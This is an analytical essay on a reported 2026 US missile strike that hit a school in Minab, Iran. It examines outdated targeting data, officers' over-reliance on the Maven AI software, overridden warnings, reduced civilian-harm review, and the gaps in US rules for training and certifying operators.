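On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The record describing the target was years out of date, whereas the software in the Air Force's experiments had built plans from newly prepared data. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published the results, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

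### What the public evidence shows

Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor later lowered the official count to 156. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the war began about an hour before the strike. The school was already closing, and many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the site, the second within about a minute of the first.

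The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published by The Business Standard). Anyone who compared old and recent satellite images, or searched the web, could have learned that part of the base had become a school.

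The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

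### How the school became a target

The fullest account of the decision comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran the Bloomberg story as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials described a series of missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic decision.

The first was in the records. The main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting, still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the database. In the weeks before the war, analysts could not update every record. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary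 of a CNN report. This order was reasonable, because a record of a mobile launcher can be useless within hours while most buildings stay the same for years, but it left fixed sites such as Minab largely unchecked.

Staff at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, then entered the site into Maven with other possible targets. The Guard's naval forces were high on their list, and the site was recommended as a target for the first day. Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

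After that, specialists in imagery and targeting, lawyers and commanders normally review the target. How closely each of them looked at Minab is not public. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders said that people usually check each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can send the images to software that looks for changes from older ones.

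Under this procedure, a reviewer could have missed the change at Minab. An up-to-date image would have shown some buildings and a wall, and the wall would have seemed suspicious only to someone who knew it was not there in 2013. The software that could have detected the change runs only after a reviewer becomes suspicious. Running the comparison every time would be safer for fixed sites with old records.

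Bloomberg and CNN both reported the analyst's note, which makes it more credible. But they may have spoken to some of the same officials, and some of those officials may have wanted to shift blame to another office.

### The alert that staff expected

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

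If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by failing to check the site when no alert appeared. Their mistake differed slightly from those in Skitka's flight simulator, where the aid normally announced events but occasionally missed one. The Central Command staff were apparently waiting for a kind of alert that Maven did not give, so the lack of one was no evidence that the record was current. The crew of the Gettysburg similarly believed, wrongly, that their identification equipment was working.

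Operator training could correct such a belief with little effort. An instructor would have to tell trainees which checks Maven does and does not perform, and a short quiz would show who had misunderstood. When the missiles hit Minab, the Army was still writing its standard operator course, and nobody has published what instruction the Central Command staff had received. A course can also create the false belief. In the unofficial draft lessons for Maven, the instructor tells trainees that the system's data is "always current".

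Those drafts also ask trainees to find the time of a dashboard's last update, which would not have revealed that the site was a school. A database can send Maven a new copy of a record this morning even if nobody has looked at the building since 2013. An officer therefore needs the date when somebody last confirmed what the site was used for. If the file does not contain that date, the officer should treat the site as unconfirmed.

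Officers who knew this might still not act on it. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message knew the rule they were breaking, and Skitka's warnings did not reduce errors of omission. The Berlin students did watch more closely after practising with an aid that missed faults. A targeting course could offer similar practice using files that contain a ten-year-old record, a recent image with a playground in one corner, and no warning.

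Palantir's reply may be accurate about its contract, but the officers who use Maven have probably never read that contract. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir employees, including former senior officers, work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, and could presumably have corrected the staff's belief if anyone had asked.

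### The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

However, CNN's sources say there were warnings. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the report.

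Both accounts could be true. Commanders may have seen the warnings in the software for developing targets and set them aside, while staff who worked on the same targets in Maven saw none. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed the warnings. If Maven normally displayed such warnings, the staff had some reason to expect them.

The two mistakes also call for different lessons. The staff needed to know what Maven does not check. The commanders, if CNN's sources are right, had the correct alert but chose to act quickly instead of heeding it. A six-hour course on the software would not have changed that choice. Exercises for senior officers might, if the umpires attached consequences to ignoring some of the warnings and showed the commanders afterwards which ones they should have heeded.

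Commanders could easily get used to overriding such warnings, because much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 records carry an age warning and that six of those 600 sites have since become civilian. A commander who overrides every warning will be right 594 times. But if it takes an analyst 20 minutes to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, 40 analysts could check all 600 sites in five hours. The warnings are worth checking even if only 1% are right, because each check takes 20 minutes and ignoring a correct warning can kill a school full of children.

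### Speed and missing reviewers

The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The missiles hit the school in the first two hours of the war, so the reviews must have taken place before the war began, and the strike rate is not a measure of how long they took. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for settling the target list.

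Staff used to need hours to draw up such a list and work out how the proposed targets fitted an operation's aims, but people involved in the inquiry said Maven had already cut much of this to several minutes. The work involves choosing among targets, so doing it faster does not have to weaken verification, and staff could have spent the saved hours checking old records. But a person who compiles a list by hand has to open each record and may notice that it dates from 2013. When software compiles the list, nobody opens the records unless that becomes a separate task.

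The pace slowed after the first day but remained high. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of about one every three minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In July, the head of Central Command, Adm. Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Such a shortage can tempt a headquarters to accept weaker targets, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender.

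Central Command also had fewer people assigned to look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which once had around 200 people, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. The officials told Bloomberg that no member of the team reviewed Minab, and they blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review was not required but had become routine. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among recent improvements in US targeting, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before approving it.

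Bloomberg's report acknowledges that it is unclear whether a full team would have noticed the school. But the team's work was a more independent check than another signature on the same target file, because these teams start by mapping where civilians live and work, not from the record that lists a building as a naval base. The cut is also a better-documented cause than the staff's belief about Maven, since former personnel and several news organisations have described it, while nobody has explained where the belief came from.

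### People, old data or AI

Several early reports suggested that AI was not to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. The Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that somebody had almost certainly supplied the coordinates for the strike. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because it could have compared images or searched the web.

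This view is convincing about where the wrong information came from. Nobody has presented evidence that Maven mistook a school for a barracks, and a clerk with a paper map would have passed on the same old classification. The view is less convincing about why nobody caught the mistake. The later accounts of over-reliance also describe a human failure, but one in which people left a check to software that did not perform it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, made a similar distinction in Albergotti's article. He warned against relying too heavily on machine outputs and said that finding the right balance between people and machines would be a crucial part of future training.

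Although AI could have found the school, the military may not have been using it to look. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for an image comparison. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

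On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

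The mission's finding fits CNN's account better than Bloomberg's description of the staff, because a commander who overrides a warning knows there is a risk, while an officer who wrongly believes that Maven would have raised an alert may not. The mission also reported that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That intelligence and an old database entry are different reasons for the strike, but they could have reinforced each other. Only the Pentagon's own report could show how much each mattered.

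### An inquiry that officers cannot learn from

The Pentagon's investigator submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, the Defense Secretary's advisers were planning to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. After the Vincennes shootdown in 1988, the Pentagon published its investigation within seven weeks.

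The delay affects military learning as well as public accountability. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. An instructor teaching the case in 2026 would have had to rely on newspapers.

By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. One of Cohen's sources said the command could have done both at once. Lewis considers checking strikes afterwards more important than whether a person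 or a machine made the decision, because a military that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools are helping.

Congress may force a partial release. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar aims. But the House deadline would not start until the investigation is complete, and in October the Pentagon said it was still ongoing.

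### More AI to check the intelligence

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions look for anything that would disqualify the target, and for inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. They have already caught some anomalies. Central Command has refilled a handful of its civilian-harm posts, and in October it held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced any change in how it trains Maven's users.

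The new functions give users roughly what some of them wrongly thought they already had. They are an improvement because software can compare thousands of images without getting tired. But they also give officers a better reason to be reassured when no alert appears. Suppose 100 sites on a long target list have become civilian. The table shows how many would stay on the list, using invented figures for how many the software flags and how many of the rest are found by people.

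| Software flags | People find among the rest | Sites still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 40% | 50% | 30 |
| 40% | 0% | 60 |
| 70% | 0% | 30 |
| 70% | 50% | 15 |

If the software finds 40% of the errors and people stop checking, the list will be worse than it was before the software was introduced. If it finds 70%, the list will improve even if people stop checking, though only half as many errors would remain if they continued. Officers cannot tell which case applies, because "some anomalies" covers only the errors the software found, not those it missed. Central Command could estimate the share it finds by adding old records of known schools and hospitals to a practice list and counting how many the software flags.

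The software can also miss information that its sources leave out. If the 2019 note is still in an unconnected system, the software will not find it by rechecking the main database. Software that compares satellite images could have detected the wall and the play markings, but not a clinic that had moved into an unchanged building.

A different design would depend less on alerts. Maven could show beside every target the date when a person last confirmed what it was used for, and block any target from being passed on if that date was too old. The officer would then see a gap in the record that was not visible before. Commanders in a hurry could still override the block, so the software would have to record who did it and why.

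### Maven's early use in Somalia

Minab is one case, and comparing many strikes would better test how AI affects civilians. Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt at such a comparison on 18 November. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle air base in December 2017. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

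It is unclear whether Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders can compare periods but not strikes with and without AI. Other things changed at about the same time, including the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which President Trump loosened in March 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Such loose conditions could lead to more civilian deaths with or without AI.

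Total civilian harm can also rise while the risk per strike falls. If 4 of 20 strikes harm civilians in one year and 6 of 60 do so in the next, the risk per strike has halved, but more strikes have harmed civilians. Maven would have contributed to the increase if the extra strikes were possible only because it found targets faster. The study's weaker claim, that nobody has shown a reduction in harm, is therefore more useful, because it leaves the Pentagon to produce evidence that only it has.

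Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat, who told NPR he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to decide whether the people in it were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, which might have shown how the commander interpreted the detection.

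## Rules on operator training and who enforces them

The US armed services must certify the training of people who operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Officers who use Maven may fall outside this rule, because Maven recommends targets and a separate weapon fires at them. Other laws, orders and declarations call for AI training in broader terms, but none of the main ones requires officers to pass a test before relying on an AI system's recommendations.

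### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers advice

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires each service to "certify that operators have been trained in system capabilities", doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each service must also review the training periodically and make sure that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

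Three senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before they are fielded, checking among other things whether operators have adequate training. The Deputy Defense Secretary can waive this review in urgent cases, but the service must still certify its operators. That duty also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected and do not need the senior review.

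The directive sets no test, pass mark or interval for retesting, so a military service might be able to comply just by recording attendance at a course. The service that wants the weapon also certifies the people who will use it.

It is unclear whether the directive covers Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", which is much of what Maven does. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. A launcher's built-in targeting computer is clearly part of a weapon system, but it is harder to call Maven part of any one weapon because it serves many weapons and also tracks broken trucks.

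On the narrow reading, an officer could get the same list of possible targets from a launcher's computer or from Maven, but the service would have to certify the officer's training only for the launcher. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, with doctrine and training to match. This would close the gap, but the directive's testing rules would then also apply to changes in Maven's software, which could slow useful updates.

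The Pentagon had a chance to settle the question in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. A week later, Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision.

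Advice and action may also become harder to separate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not release it. The new version refers to future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if Maven did begin to initiate strikes, the certification duty would probably apply to its operators. Their job would then resemble that of a crew running a Patriot system in automatic mode, which Hawley doubted training could fully prepare people for.

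### Broader promises to train

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. The declaration covers AI that gives advice more clearly, because its description of AI includes machines that generate recommendations. States that endorse it should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias", which Directive 3000.09 does not mention. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and no inspectors check whether governments follow it.

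The UN talks are narrower and cover only lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 the expert group called on states to give operators appropriate training and instructions where necessary. States agreed on basic elements of a definition of these weapons in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, and a review conference was due to consider the next steps in November. The usual definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a treaty based on it would probably not cover Maven or Israel's Lavender. The Geneva Conventions already oblige states to teach their troops the law of war, but an officer who knows that law well may still not notice that a target record is ten years old.

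Congress has mostly given the Pentagon duties to manage its workforce. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 required it to assess gaps in AI skills and set measures for training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The act also made officials responsible for developing qualification and training programmes for digital specialists. The Congressional Research Service mentions further workforce provisions passed since 2025 but describes none that would stop an untrained officer from using an AI tool.

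Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an AI curriculum. "Relevant personnel" must be "trained to employ AI systems in accordance with applicable guidance" and understand the limitations of the latest AI. The memorandum does not define relevant personnel or require a test. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it sets no penalty for a headquarters that gives untrained people access to AI systems, and nobody can use it to sue the government.

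The defence bills for fiscal 2027 could give instructors better material. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the Senate committee's version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, as well as a collection of reports on failures and near misses. Instructors could then use an incident in which an officer rejected a false target as a case for the next class. The bill would also require the Pentagon to study how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", which would address the lack of evidence on skill decay among officers.

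The House's version of the defence policy bill, passed on 22 July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's version also included a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

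### What the GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined whether the Pentagon follows its own AI plans. Its latest report, published on 14 October 2026, covers a 2022 plan for "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for AI that is reliable, traceable and under proper human control. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times. Each effort counts equally, whatever its size, so the total does not show how much of the important work remains.

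The division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was reorganising. A working council on responsible AI, which lets parts of the Pentagon share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations said they had run into problems during those months that more cooperation could have eased.

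The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Without monitoring, instructors cannot tell trainees how often a tool is wrong in current conditions. However, the sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the responsible-AI principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

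An older problem is that the Pentagon could not identify its AI workers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that nobody was responsible for finishing the steps needed to do so, including developing a qualification programme. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish related work by March 2027. GAO had received no further update by September 2025. In October 2026, it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on this and another open recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov.

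The other recommendation was to define which organisations do what in AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Pentagon accepted it in March 2022 and now expects to carry it out by April 2027, five years after accepting it. Until then, a headquarters has to work without knowing who is responsible for training Maven's users.

Even a complete list of AI workers would probably leave out most officers who use AI. The GAO was writing about jobs that require AI skills, such as computer science, but a logistics officer may use Maven without having one. For training, the list of Maven's account holders would be more useful, and the Pentagon already has it.

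The GAO cannot force the Pentagon to act. The Pentagon accepted the two new recommendations in the GAO's October report, which were to fill the division's staffing needs and to give the council a formal charter. By 22 October, only eight days after the report, it had carried out neither. Congress has more power. The Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet particular objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress could set a similar condition for training, for example by restricting travel until the Pentagon publishes how many Maven users have passed a test.

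The Pentagon's test office could provide another check, because under Directive 3000.09 it evaluates whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But Liang reported that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds. Some officers have faced consequences after an accident, as Gettysburg's captain did, but this does not reveal which operators on other ships are untrained.

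### How pilots qualify

Aviation has much stricter rules for individuals. An Air Force pilot takes written, simulator and flight tests with an examiner, normally at least every 17 months, and some checks are unannounced. A pilot who fails can fly only under supervision until completing more training and passing a new test. Pilots also have to practise certain tasks often enough between tests to remain current, which limits skill decay.

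| | Air Force pilot | Weapon operator under Directive 3000.09 | Marine taking the basic AI course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A flight examiner | The service | The unit records completion |
| Test | Written, simulator and flight | None specified | None mentioned |
| Repeated | At least every 17 months | No interval for operators; the service reviews its training "periodically" | No |
| After failure | Supervised flying, retraining and a new test | Not specified | Not applicable |

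The middle column gives only the directive's minimum, and a service may require much more for a particular weapon. A service can also test crews on the wrong skills when certifying them, as the Army did when it tested Patriot crews on set procedures.

A useful test for Maven would instead mix sound and false recommendations. Suppose a half-hour test contains ten of each, and officers must catch at least eight of the false ones to pass. An officer who catches 90% of false recommendations in the long run would pass 93% of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass 17% of the time. Only about 3% of the weaker officers would pass two tests in a row. The test would also need a limit on how many sound recommendations officers could wrongly reject.

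Maven could enforce such a qualification through its user accounts. An officer who failed could keep using the map and filing reports, but the software would require a qualified colleague to approve any target. Like supervised flying, this would avoid locking a staff officer out during a war. It would still slow a headquarters where few people had passed, which would tempt commanders to make the test easier.

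### Software that changes every month

A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for years, but the model inside Maven could change several times between two tests. If it changed every month and officers repeated the six-hour operator course each time, they would spend 72 hours a year, nearly two working weeks. Taking the half-hour test every month instead would require six hours a year. Testing all 100,000 Maven users this way would take 600,000 hours a year, but most of them never approve a target. If, hypothetically, 5,000 did, testing only them would take 30,000 hours a year.

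Monthly tests may also be unnecessary when an update only moves a button. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that software changes have not weakened a weapon's critical safety features, but it does not require operators to requalify. A rule in a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems could help decide when they should requalify. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services will repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use only if "a material change creates a new risk".

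Overall accuracy is a poor way to identify such a change. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each get 50 of the same 1,000 test cases wrong, but share only ten mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, yet 40 of the new version's 50 mistakes would be unfamiliar to an officer who had learned the old version's faults. Testers could compare the two sets of mistakes before each release and show officers the new ones. Only a large difference would require a new test.

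In civil aviation, regulators already decide how much extra training pilots need when a manufacturer changes an aircraft. This process went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the extra training short, and US regulators accepted a computer lesson without simulator time. The lesson did not mention new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators later required simulator training. A company that supplies military AI, or an office with a target for releasing models quickly, should therefore not decide alone whether an update is minor.

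### The argument that delay is the greater risk

The administration argues that slow adoption is more dangerous than imperfect AI. In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth called military AI a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained about committees that take months or years to decide. In his June memorandum, Trump blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that America's competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

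The argument is strongest for defence against drones. If a base has a tested jammer but no permission to use it, soldiers may die in an attack that it could have stopped. The counter-drone memorandum tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to write down their reasons for refusing a request. This corrects a bias towards delay, since an official who approves a faulty system may be blamed for an accident, while few people notice the harm when a system arrives late.

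But requiring a written reason only for refusals can create the opposite bias, toward approval. Such a rule suits a jammer better than a list of buildings to bomb, where a day's delay often does little harm and a mistake can kill civilians. Age warnings were reportedly overridden for "expediency" before the Minab strike, which shows that a preference for speed can affect the choice of targets as well as the purchase of software.

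Testing operators also need not delay new software. The Pentagon could release a model to everyone on the first day and require the half-hour test only of people who approve targets. It already has a similar rule for programmers. An instruction that took effect on 8 September promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster, but treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

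Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The GAO similarly argues that filling the vacant posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. This is plausible where people avoid a tool because they do not trust it, as some Marines do. It is not always true, because a careful review sometimes ends with a decision not to field a system. In a September letter, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons worried that the agencies were putting adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. The Pentagon could answer part of that concern, and strengthen its case for speed, by publishing how often its trained operators catch a false recommendation.
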